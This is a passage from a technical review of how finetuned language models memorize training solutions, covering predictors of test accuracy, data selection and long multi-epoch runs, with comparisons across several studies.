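Kang and colleagues report one R² for each full set of runs, and these values show that the measure can at least distinguish good runs from bad ones. It remains unclear how well the measure ranks models that training accuracy can't distinguish. An R² for only the checkpoints with training accuracy above, say, 95% would answer this directly. Restricting the set further to the models with the best test accuracy would show whether the measure can help choose between two sensible learning rates.

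### What a small validation set would do

Calibration requires some held-out questions with known answers, and an experimenter who has them could skip the measure and test every model on them directly.

The validation set can be small. With one response per question and an accuracy around 60%, a set of 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points. About 180 questions are enough to match the typical error of 3.7 points calculated earlier for an R² of 0.94. Part of that 3.7 is noise in the test scores, and allowing for it raises the number to a little over 200, or about 3% of the GSM8K training set. The estimate would also be unbiased for any model, learning rate or training length, and wouldn't require calibrating a threshold.

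Using the validation set also takes less compute. Sampling four responses to each of 7,500 training questions after each of six epochs takes 180,000 responses, while sampling one response to each validation question at the end takes 500. Averaging over a few hundred randomly chosen training questions would remove most of this difference, but the experimenter would still have to sample during training, because the accuracy before memorization can't be recovered from the final model.

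Ruan and colleagues tested validation accuracy as a way to choose a checkpoint. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on MetaMathQA, a dataset built partly from GSM8K and MATH, and held back some of its questions for validation. They used LoRA and its variant PiSSA. The in-distribution score below averages accuracy on the GSM8K and MATH test sets, and the out-of-distribution score averages accuracy on other mathematical tests.

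| Method | Criterion for choosing the checkpoint | Epoch chosen | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Validation accuracy | 9 | 53.00% | 67.88% |
| LoRA | Validation perplexity | 2 | 51.70% | 70.56% |
| LoRA | Best out-of-distribution accuracy | 1 | 51.25% | 71.32% |
| PiSSA | Validation accuracy | 10 | 51.40% | 65.52% |
| PiSSA | Validation perplexity | 2 | 48.45% | 65.46% |
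| PiSSA | Best out-of-distribution accuracy | 1 | 48.55% | 68.04% |

For both methods, selecting checkpoints by validation accuracy gave the best in-distribution score, so selecting by accuracy before memorization could at most have matched it. It might have done worse under PiSSA, where in-distribution accuracy was about three points higher at epoch 10 than at epoch 2. If the model had already memorized most of the training solutions by epoch 2, its accuracy before memorization could hardly have risen to reflect the later improvement.

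Choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy lost about 3.4 points with LoRA and 2.5 with PiSSA on the out-of-distribution tests, where the first epoch was best. There is no particular reason to expect accuracy before memorization to avoid this loss, because Kang and colleagues assume that training and test questions come from the same source, and they tune the threshold so that accuracy before memorization matches accuracy on such a test set.

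The measure still has uses that a validation set lacks. It scores each training question separately, and Kang and colleagues use these scores to find answers that break under small changes to the prompt and to decide what new data to collect. The measure could also help an experimenter who has chosen the settings with a validation set and wants to train a final model on all the data. This leaves no held-out questions, but a threshold from the earlier runs could provide a check on the final one. This should be feasible because one to three runs can be enough to calibrate the threshold, though those runs would have to resemble the final run closely.

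### Follow-up work

No other group appears to have recomputed the measure on new finetuning runs. Ruan and colleagues call the study by Kang and colleagues the work most similar to their own, but their main experiments examine how test accuracy changes after a model has memorized its training set, and do not test the prediction. Du and colleagues' results on mislabelled sums support the prediction only by analogy.

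*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) comes closer to explaining why subtracting memorization might work. The study compares a model's training accuracy on an algorithmic task with its accuracy on random suffixes, which follow no rule and can only be memorized. While validation accuracy was first rising from zero, the quantities approximately satisfied

*training accuracy ≈ validation accuracy + accuracy on the random suffixes*

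For example, if the model had 50% training accuracy and 15% accuracy on the suffixes, its validation accuracy would be about 35%. This method also estimates test accuracy from training accuracy and a measure of memorization, but it needs no tuned threshold. The subtraction worked only early on, because once validation accuracy was high, training accuracy reached its ceiling while accuracy on the suffixes kept rising. Taking the best accuracy before memorization avoids this failure because later memorization doesn't reduce the score.

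A single threshold may not suit every example. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier to predict which examples a model will memorize, using only information from the pretrained model. In most cases its AUC was at least 0.9, meaning it ranked a random memorized example above a random unmemorized one at least 90% of the time. The classifier also worked on other subject areas, model families and model sizes. The study uses a different definition of memorization, based on verbatim copying. Still, if the text of an example largely determines how soon a model copies it, some questions will have low accuracy before memorization because their solutions are easy to copy, even if the model could have learned to solve them.

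Easily copied solutions would matter less when all the runs use the same training questions, since every run would have the same ones. They would matter more when comparing datasets, and may be part of why each dataset needs its own threshold.

Recent advice on choosing checkpoints relies on held-out data instead. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on finetuning with long worked solutions. For models that will go on to reinforcement learning, it suggests choosing checkpoints by validation loss and by Pass@*k* (the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct) with a large *k*. Its main text does not mention accuracy before memorization.

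*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) compared predictors of mathematical reasoning performance after reinforcement learning, using Llama3, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen3 models and more than a million GPU hours. Accuracy straight after finetuning was often a misleading predictor of accuracy after reinforcement learning. Using held-out loss or Pass@k instead raised R² and rank correlation by up to 0.5. A developer who plans further training could therefore choose the wrong checkpoint even with a perfect estimate of each finetuned model's test accuracy.

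## Evidence from single training examples

An average over thousands of questions can match test accuracy even if each question's score is unreliable, because errors in the individual scores cancel out. Kang and colleagues therefore made finetuned models deviate from the solutions they had memorized, to test separately whether a question's learning history shows how firmly a model has learned to solve it.

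### Forcing a different opening

Kang and colleagues used two models, one finetuned on GSM8K and one on MATH, each for six epochs at a peak learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. Both models answered their original training questions almost perfectly. The researchers then started each response with "First" or "We know that" and let the model continue. The target trace for the clips question begins with "Natalia sold", so a response that begins with "First" departs from it immediately. Either phrase could open a valid solution, so a model that can solve the problem should still reach 72, but one that has only memorized the trace probably won't.

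Accuracy dropped sharply with both phrases, most of all on questions with low accuracy before memorization. The models generally still reached the right answer on questions where accuracy before memorization was high.

This agreement is partly expected, because both numbers measure how well the model solves a question in words other than those of the trace. The test mainly shows that a model could solve the same questions after six epochs as in the early ones. This is informative because memorization might have destroyed the earlier ability. It also fits Du and colleagues' addition model, which could still complete a true sum after memorizing a wrong one.

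It is less clear whether the learning history predicts the drop any better than difficulty alone. A problem with eight steps is harder than one with two, both in the second epoch and when the model is forced to begin its solution with "First". Elsewhere in the study, Kang and colleagues use the number of lines in a GSM8K solution to measure difficulty, but they do not report whether it predicts the drop equally well. The forced phrases might also lower accuracy by themselves. Trying them on test questions, which the model has not memorized, would show by how much.

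In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) also use altered problems to argue that ordinary finetuning makes models brittle. They asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to a triangle, varied one of its angles, and sometimes added the misleading words "right angle". They also asked which angles in a circle with a tangent were 90°. Models often relied on keywords without checking the conditions. But they did so even before finetuning, and the questions were new yes-or-no questions, not altered training examples. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a correct training answer depends on remembered text.

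Peng and colleagues propose a remedy, Theorem-SFT, which trains a model on theorems, with their conditions and counterexamples, instead of on worked solutions. On 500 MATH test problems, a Llama model with three billion weights scored 30.6% before finetuning, 23.4% after ordinary finetuning and 39.4% after Theorem-SFT. This suggests that the choice of text to imitate matters a great deal. But the comparison isn't quite even, because a prompted language model wrote the definitions, examples and counterexamples, which can contain knowledge that the original solutions lack. Ordinary finetuning did raise the score of another model, Mistral-7B, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

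### Forgetting events

Several years earlier, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) tracked single examples in image classifiers. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, they counted forgetting events, which occur when a network misclassifies a training example that it classified correctly at the previous check. Checking every example after every update would take too much computation, so they checked each one only when it came up in training, just before the update.

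In all five runs on CIFAR-10, the network learned the same 31.3% of the training images and never forgot them. On MNIST the figure was 91.7%. The number of times the network forgot each CIFAR-10 image had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs with different random seeds, so it depends much more on the image than on chance. When the experimenters changed 20% of the labels at random, the images forgotten most often were mislabelled, and the network never learned a mislabelled image without later forgetting it.

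They also took 5,000 images that the network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, then trained a network on the two groups in turn, switching every 20 epochs. Training on the forgettable images did little harm to accuracy on the unforgettable ones, but training on the unforgettable images did much more harm to accuracy on the forgettable ones. Forgetting in one run thus predicted what a network would retain in another.

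Toneva and colleagues suggest that the forgettable images "support" the unforgettable ones. A network keeps classifying a plane against a clear sky correctly because it learns the same features from many other images. If so, the network could probably classify an unforgettable image without having trained on it, and the image would have a low leave-one-out memorization value.

This also explains why the network could do without such images. Removing 30% of CIFAR-10, starting with the least forgotten images, left test accuracy about the same, while removing images at random lowered it quickly. A further experiment removed 5,000 images at a time. The drop in accuracy mostly grew with the number of forgetting events, but it was smaller again for the most forgotten images, some of which may have been mislabelled.

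### Confidence and variability

A forgetting event shows only that an answer changed from right to wrong. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) instead recorded the probability that a model gave to each training example's correct label after every epoch. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. Correctness is the share of epochs in which the model chose the correct label. Here are three invented examples from a task with two possible answers.

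| Invented example | Probability of the correct label, epochs 1 to 4 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 4/4 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 2/4 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0/4 | 0 |

The hard example has no forgetting events because the model never got it right. Toneva and colleagues treat such examples as forgotten infinitely often so that they aren't ranked with the easy ones.

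Swayamdipta and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa-large, a larger version of the language model in Johnson and Zhang's experiments, on four datasets. In one, WinoGrande, the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two options. They then retrained the model on different thirds of the data and used an older set of similar puzzles as the out-of-distribution test.

| Training data | WinoGrande validation accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
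|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third chosen by forgetting events | 75.5% | 84.8% |
| Third that was hardest to learn | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most variable third of the examples gave out-of-distribution accuracy 1.6 points higher than training on the full dataset, with results varying by about half a point between seeds. Selecting examples by forgetting events beat random selection on WinoGrande itself but not on the out-of-distribution test. Forgetting counts may be less informative in finetuning than in a 200-epoch run on images, because finetuning usually lasts only a few epochs and a model has few chances to forget an example.

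A model can fail to learn from a small training set that contains only highly variable examples. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on the most variable 17% of the data, it did no better than chance, although a random 17% was enough for it to learn the task. When they replaced a tenth of the variable examples with easy ones, the model learned successfully. The value of an example therefore depends on the rest of the training set as well as on how the model's predictions for that example change during training.

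A poor history can also mean that the label is wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect wrong labels from confidence alone, then re-annotated some WinoGrande examples by hand. Of the examples the classifier flagged, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others.

Later work has used other summaries of an example's history. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up an example's loss over all of training and use the total to estimate how far the model has memorized it. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that how well a language model retains training data depends on when in training the data appeared, and that the optimizer's settings predict this dependence. Reshuffling the examples in every epoch should average out most of this effect,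 but in a single pass a model may retain an example poorly only because of when it appeared.

### Choosing which data to add

Kang and colleagues used their scores to decide what new training data to collect. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Finetune a model on the current data and compute accuracy before memorization for each original training question.
2. Select the questions that score below 0.75.
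3. Have GPT rephrase questions from this group, and add the results to the training data.
4. Repeat, for five rounds in total.

With Llama3 8B on GSM8K, this needed half as much data as random selection to reach the same test accuracy, a twofold gain in sample efficiency. The gain was 1.5-fold with DeepSeekMath 7B, a model pretrained for mathematics, on the three easiest levels of MATH.

They also compared the procedure with two other rules for finding difficult questions. Instruction-following difficulty divides the perplexity of a solution given its question by the perplexity of the solution alone. A ratio near 1 means that the question hardly helps the model predict the solution, so the question is classed as difficult. The other rule measured difficulty by the number of lines in the solution for GSM8K and by the dataset's own difficulty levels for MATH. Both rules did worse than selecting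 questions by accuracy before memorization. The 2024 version reports the 1.5- to 2-fold gain only over random selection, while the abstract of the conference version, by Kang and colleagues, extends it to the other techniques.

The comparison was fair in some respects. Each rival rule selected examples from the hardest 50% of GSM8K or 75% of MATH, which roughly matched the share of examples that scored below 0.75 under Kang and colleagues' rule. All the models trained with the same settings.

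But Kang and colleagues rescored the questions in every round, whereas the rival rules used one fixed pool of questions. Some of their method's advantage may come from this updating, which they could also have applied to instruction-following difficulty. To compute instruction-following difficulty, they needed a model with some training on the task but none on the training questions, so they finetuned one on the test set. They used this model only for scoring, so it did not leak answers into the evaluated models. If the test set influenced which questions were selected, it more likely helped this rival rule than hurt it.

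Sample efficiency also doesn't measure the compute used to select examples. Random selection needs no scoring, while the full procedure needs five finetuning runs with sampled responses to every original question. This extra compute may be worthwhile if people have to write each new problem, but much less so if GPT can rephrase thousands of questions cheaply.

If rephrasing a question the model already solves reliably adds nothing, random selection would waste about half of its new examples on GSM8K and a quarter on MATH. Avoiding this waste would make the new data 2 times as efficient on GSM8K and about 1.3 times on MATH, which is close to the reported gains and may explain their size. The other selection rules chose pools of the same size but did worse, presumably because a question with a long solution isn't always hard for the model.

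Sampling answers from the pretrained model before finetuning would identify the unsolved questions with less compute. Kang and colleagues did not include this baseline, which would have shown whether the learning history is needed.

The procedure could also multiply errors in the training data. If a question has a wrong target answer, a model that solves it correctly gets a score of zero until it memorizes the trace. The question would then stay in the selected group, and GPT might rephrase it many times with the same wrong answer. Swayamdipta and colleagues' results suggest checking the lowest-scoring questions by hand first.

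### Predicting which texts a model will copy

Each of these histories requires training on the example. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* instead predicts from the pretrained model which texts a finetuned model will copy. The classifier uses six features:

- how far a standard compression program can shrink the text
- the text's perplexity
- how much the loss varies between tokens
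- the size of the gradient
- how far the loss on the text falls after one update on that text alone
- the same fall as a share of the starting loss.

The classifier learns from one finetuning run in which the experimenters have checked which sequences the model memorized. They finetuned models for one epoch on a million sequences from each of several sources, such as web pages, code and emails. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly, and they excluded sequences that the pretrained model could already reproduce. The share memorized by Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion weights, ranged from 0.015% for web pages to 4.6% for emails. For Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the classifier's AUC was between 0.81 and 1.0, and it declined for the two largest models.

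When memorization is this rare, a classifier with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms. Among the 0.1% of web sequences that the classifier ranked highest, only about 6% were memorized, although that is about 380 times the base rate.

Compressibility alone was a weak predictor, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.78 for Pythia, while the gradient-based features alone reached at least 0.93 on five of the six sources. On most sources, the loss on many of the memorized sequences fell unusually far after a single update. But ease of learning didn't fully explain memorization. Among sequences that were equally easy for the model to learn, the memorized ones usually shared many more short phrases with the rest of the finetuning data than the unmemorized ones did.

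These results are evidence that how readily a model copies a text is partly fixed before finetuning begins. Some questions may therefore score low on Kang and colleagues' measure just because their traces are easy to copy. The results do not predict test accuracy, since the finetuning texts are ordinary documents and the classifier predicts copying rather than correct answers.

An experimenter could check how much this matters by measuring the one-step fall in loss for every GSM8K trace before finetuning, then repeating the "First" test on groups of questions whose traces are equally easy to copy. If low-scoring questions were still the fragile ones within each group, the speed of copying could not explain the result.

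The researchers also removed the 10% of sequences that the classifier ranked most likely to be memorized, then finetuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B again. On code, memorization fell from 3.72% to 1.87%, compared with 3.65% after removing a random 10%. On web pages, it fell to zero. Perplexity on held-out text rose by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on each of five standard benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 points. In these runs, reducing memorization had little effect on performance. But the models had memorized less than 5% of their data in a single epoch, whereas Kang and colleagues' models often memorized most of theirs over several epochs.

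## Long finetuning runs in which memorization does not lower test accuracy

In many long finetuning runs, test accuracy stays about level long after the model has memorized the training solutions. In some, it rises for as long as the model is still memorizing. This suggests that memorization is not harmful in itself.

### Held-out perplexity rises while accuracy holds

Ruan and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 MetaMathQA examples. On the GSM8K test set, they tracked accuracy, measured as the share of correct final answers, and the perplexity of the reference solutions. At high learning rates, test perplexity fell at first and then climbed steeply, while accuracy stayed roughly level. They call this over-memorization. A lower learning rate only delayed it. At 2×10⁻⁵, test perplexity was still fairly low after 10 epochs but had reached 16 after 20, while accuracy remained above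 70%. When they finetuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, test perplexity began to rise around the third epoch.

Their explanation starts from the loss, which rewards only the token that appears in the trace. Each update raises that token's score and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. On the clips problem, this raises the score of "Natalia" and lowers the score of "In", although a solution that opens with "In April" would be just as good. Over many epochs, the model becomes very sure of one way to write a solution. On a new problem, its most likely wording may still lead to the right answer, but the reference solution will often be worded differently.

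A few tokens can account for most of the rise in perplexity. Suppose a reference solution has 100 tokens, and the model gives 90 of them a probability of 1 and the other ten, where it prefers another wording, a probability of 0.1 each. The perplexity is about 1.26. If further training cuts those ten probabilities to 0.0001, the perplexity doubles to 2.51, but the model still prefers the same solution as before. Ruan and colleagues found that mostly the same tokens had high perplexity in their models before and after over-memorization, but that the values became far more extreme.

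Validation loss, averaged per token, is the logarithm of perplexity on held-out solutions, so it misleads in the same way. Kopiczko and colleagues found that as they gave Olmo3-7B more epochs on long worked solutions, its loss on 1,000 held-out examples rose substantially while its test accuracy improved. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports the same for models finetuned to act as agents on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the checkpoint that solved the most development questions always came from the third epoch or later. Stopping when validation loss starts to rise would have ended these runs too early. (Held-out loss can still be useful for other purposes, such as predicting accuracy after reinforcement learning, as *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found.)

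The evidence from Ruan and colleagues' other tasks is uneven. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, perplexity rose from 1.82 after two epochs to 4.08 after ten, while accuracy went from 47.0% to 50.6%, a change within sampling error. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions that Kopiczko and colleagues also used, perplexity rose from 4.5 to 40.5 while accuracy stayed between 21.6% and 25.0%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Accuracy started at the level of guessing and had little room to fall, so the GPQA result is almost no evidence about whether memorization is harmless.

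Ruan and colleagues provide better evidence that test perplexity can differ between finetuning methods while accuracy stays the same. They weighted each token's loss by one minus the token's current probability, so that tokens the model already predicts confidently contribute little to the loss. After ten epochs, test perplexity was less than half that of ordinary finetuning, but GSM8K accuracy was 76.4% with both methods.

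### What seven more epochs cost

Ruan and colleagues compared two checkpoints from one run at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴ to look for damage not reflected in test accuracy. Test perplexity was about 4.5 times as high at epoch 10 as at epoch 3.

| Test | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| MATH | 28.9% | 28.5% |
| GSM8K with an added opening phrase, average of four phrases | 74.1% | 72.4% |
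| Average of six out-of-distribution tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |

They conclude that over-memorization leaves accuracy on familiar kinds of questions intact but harms robustness and out-of-distribution performance. The differences are small enough that sampling error matters. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so an accuracy of about 76% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two models depends on how often they disagree, and is also about 1.2 points if exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the problems. The 0.8-point gain on GSM8K, about ten problems, is therefore indistinguishable from no change.

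The 1.7-point gap with added phrases is less than 1.5 times that standard error. The gap had the same sign for all four phrases, ranging from 1.1 to 2.0 points, but they were all tested on the same problems and the same two checkpoints, so the four results are not independent. The difference between checkpoints is larger when each is compared with its own score without a phrase, with a drop of 1.5 points at epoch 3 and 4.0 at epoch 10. Some of that difference may be due to chance in the 76.4% scored without a phrase.

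These numbers also help to interpret the sharp drop that Kang and colleagues saw when they forced similar openings on *training* questions. On test questions, where the model has no memorized solution to disrupt, the phrases lowered accuracy by only a few points, and one of them slightly raised the accuracy of the epoch-3 checkpoint. The wording and the models differ between the two studies, but the contrast makes it more likely that Kang and colleagues' models were relying on memorized text.

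About half of the out-of-distribution gap comes from one test, the science and technology part of a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, both checkpoints probably often failed to give an answer in the expected form, and the later one failed more often. Without this test, the average falls from 68.6% to 67.4%. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on one of the other five tests, a set of harder mathematics problems. The extra training may well do some harm, but two checkpoints from one run are weak evidence for it.

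The extra epochs changed the model considerably but barely affected its accuracy on one response per question. The clearest differences were in the variety of responses and the model's confidence. A measure of distinct phrases in the responses fell from 47.7 at epoch 3 to 37.7 at epoch 10, and it fell by at least as much in all five of the other comparisons, which covered three models and two finetuning methods. With three or more responses sampled per problem, the epoch-3 checkpoint was more likely to solve the problem at least once. The epoch-10 checkpoint was also more overconfident. An attacker who used only the loss to guess which examples were in the training set would have an AUC of 0.72 at epoch 10, up from 0.59 at epoch 3.

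Averaging the weight changes of the earlier and later checkpoints gave a model that scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the out-of-distribution tests, better than either checkpoint, so the later one was not simply a worse version of the earlier one.

### Many epochs on few long solutions

Kopiczko and colleagues asked whether it is better to finetune a model on many worked solutions once or on a few of them many times. The solutions came from other language models and were up to 10,000 tokens long. They trained a separate model for each combination of dataset size (200 to 51,200 examples) and number of epochs (1 to 256) that took at most 51,200 updates. Each update used one example, so the number of updates is the number of examples times the number of epochs. The table shows the runs with 51,200 updates and at least 400 examples. Test accuracy is the average over GPQA and two years of AIME,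 a mathematics competition.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B: token accuracy | Olmo3-7B: test accuracy | Qwen3-8B: token accuracy | Qwen3-8B: test accuracy | Qwen3-4B: token accuracy | Qwen3-4B: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 15.0% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8% | 22.6% | 79.4% | 18.9% | 81.5% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 84.2% | 25.4% | 88.5% | 21.8% |
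| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 91.6% | 33.4% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 99.9% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% | 100.0% | 36.2% | 100.0% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 100.0% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 34.4% | 100.0% | 18.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% | 100.0% | 30.4% | 100.0% | 12.4% |

For all three models, a single epoch on the most data was far worse than 8 or 16 epochs on much less. The learning rate doesn't explain this, because the researchers chose it to suit the one-epoch run and then reused it. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so consistently solving one more raises the average by about 1.1 points, and the researchers used only one random seed. The differences between Olmo's last four rows are therefore meaningless, but a rise from 17% to 38% is too large to dismiss.

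Within a diagonal, the dataset shrinks as the number of epochs increases, so the table mixes the effects of more epochs and less data. In another experiment, they trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by a version of Qwen3-8B, along two diagonals, which makes it possible to separate these effects.

| Epochs | 6,400 updates: examples | 6,400 updates: test accuracy | 25,600 updates: examples | 25,600 updates: test accuracy |
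|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 | 10.6% | 25,600 | 13.3% |
| 2 | 3,200 | 17.3% | 12,800 | 18.5% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 22.1% | 6,400 | 24.1% |
| 8 | 800 | 25.4% | 3,200 | 33.3% |
| 16 | 400 | 26.1% | 1,600 | 35.5% |
| 32 | 200 | 24.5% | 800 | 30.1% |

Increasing the number of epochs from four to 16 on a fixed set of 1,600 examples raised accuracy from 22.1% to 35.5%. Increasing the number of examples from 400 to 1,600 at 16 epochs raised it from 26.1% to 35.5%. Both repetition and variety help, so the shrinking dataset hides some of the benefit of repetition. It may also cause part of the decline in the bottom rows, where Qwen3-4B's fall from 22.9% to 12.4% could come from too many epochs, from having only 400 examples, or from both. But variety made little difference when the solutions came from a much weaker model, with 16 epochs giving 20.6% on 400 examples and 20.8% on 1,600.

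*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and a different dataset of long mathematics solutions. It compared three runs of 640 updates each. Eight epochs on about 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% on GPQA. One epoch on about 20,000 examples, with the same batch size, gave 48.0% and 46.8%. The best run repeated all 20,000 examples for eight epochs and reached 66.0% and 63.3%, but it used batches eight times as large, so it took far more computation. With a fixed number of small-batch updates, repeating a small dataset therefore worked better than one pass over a larger one, though more data still helped when there was enough computation to repeat it.

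### Learning to finish an answer

A response that never reaches a final answer scores zero, however good its reasoning. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch, and 89% after 32 epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues gave a breakdown for GPQA, in an evaluation whose scores differ by a few points from their main results.

| Epochs | Responses finished | Correct, out of all responses | Correct, out of finished responses |
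|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Accuracy on GPQA tripled between one epoch and 16, but accuracy among finished responses hardly changed, going from 43.0% to 40.6%. The whole gain could therefore come from the model learning to end its responses. Its reasoning may also have improved, because the questions that the one-epoch model finished were probably easier. If so, the 43.0% overstates its ability relative to the 16-epoch model, which finished nearly the full set. Prompting the one-epoch model for a final answer when it reaches the limit, for example, would show how much of the difference in overall accuracy remains.

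Either way, this weakens the comparison with short solutions, because a GSM8K trace is only a few lines long and a finetuned model rarely has trouble finishing one. For long solutions, some of the apparent generalization from repeated training may be a habit that every training example shows in the same way.

### Training token accuracy as a stopping signal

Test accuracy mostly stopped improving around when the models had nearly memorized their training traces. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore propose using token accuracy on the training set to decide when to stop adding epochs. This token accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on dataset size.

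A developer who picks the shortest run that reaches 100.0% training token accuracy would choose 32 epochs for every model. Olmo3-7B then has a test accuracy of 38.8%, practically its best result, and Qwen3-8B has 36.2%, 1.4 points below its best. Qwen3-4B has only 22.9%, whereas its best run reached 29.1% at a token accuracy of 96.1%. Token accuracy is saturated in longer runs, so it cannot be used to detect Qwen3-4B's further decline.

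Choosing the first run above 96% token accuracy would have given a test accuracy within half a point of the best for all three models. But that threshold was chosen after seeing the test results, and nobody has tried it on a new model. It also can't be used to predict how much a larger dataset would help. In the experiment with Qwen3-8B's solutions, the 16-epoch runs on 400 and 1,600 examples probably had similar token accuracies, but their test accuracies differed by more than nine points.

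Each row in the first grid is a separate run whose learning rate decays over its planned length. If a developer starts a 128-epoch run and stops it when token accuracy reaches 96%, the learning rate will still be high, and the model may not match one from a run planned to be short. The grid is therefore better evidence for using token accuracy to choose the length of the next run than for using it to decide when to stop the current one.

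Checking answers to held-out questions avoids most of these problems, but it can still lead to selection bias. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points to this bias when developers choose among checkpoints with limited validation data. The highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The 29.1% above may also be too high for this reason, since it is the best of eight results on the test questions themselves.

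### Scores that dip and then recover

Early results can also be misleadingly bad. Ren and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-14B for eight epochs on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions, and tested it during training on mathematics (MATH500), programming (LiveCodeBench), science (GPQA) and instruction following (IFEval). The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of at most 2.5 points.

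| Epochs completed | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Average length of a GPQA response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 1 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 2 | 93.4% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 4 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
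| 8 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

After one epoch of training on mathematics, performance is better in mathematics, little changed in science, and worse in instruction following. After eight epochs, all four scores are higher than before training. Ren and colleagues argue that some earlier studies reported poor generalization from supervised finetuning because they stopped training too soon.

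The dip comes a quarter of the way through the first epoch, before the model has seen any problem twice, so memorizing repeated examples can't be the cause. The last column suggests that the dip occurs because the model quickly learns to write at great length but only later learns to make use of the extra length. At the low point, the average GPQA response ran to 23,300 tokens with a limit of 32,768, and many responses must therefore have hit the limit without an answer. On one geometry problem halfway through the first epoch, the model repeatedly identified its equation as intractable but never switched to a simpler method, and ran out of tokens. The final model made an arithmetic error on the same problem, but found it by solving the problem a second way and corrected it.

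Test accuracy does not always recover fully after a dip. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights instead of 14 billion ended slightly below its starting point on MATH500, at 56.2% compared with 58.9%, and was still writing very long responses. When Ren and colleagues finetuned the 14-billion-weight model on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5% to 6.5% and climbed back only to 20.4%. At the bottom of the dip, a forecaster would have to know a good deal about the model and the data to tell whether the loss was temporary. Response length may help, since it fell as the scores recovered.

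### When long training does overfit

Ren and colleagues also tried to make the same 14-billion-parameter model overfit. They doubled the number of epochs, kept the learning rate constant instead of letting it decay, and finally doubled the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Epochs | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10⁻⁵, decaying | 8 | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
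| 5×10⁻⁵, decaying | 16 | 95.5% | 68.7% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| 5×10⁻⁵, constant | 16 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 54.7% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| 1×10⁻⁴, constant | 16 | 90.7% | 37.0% | 30.9% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

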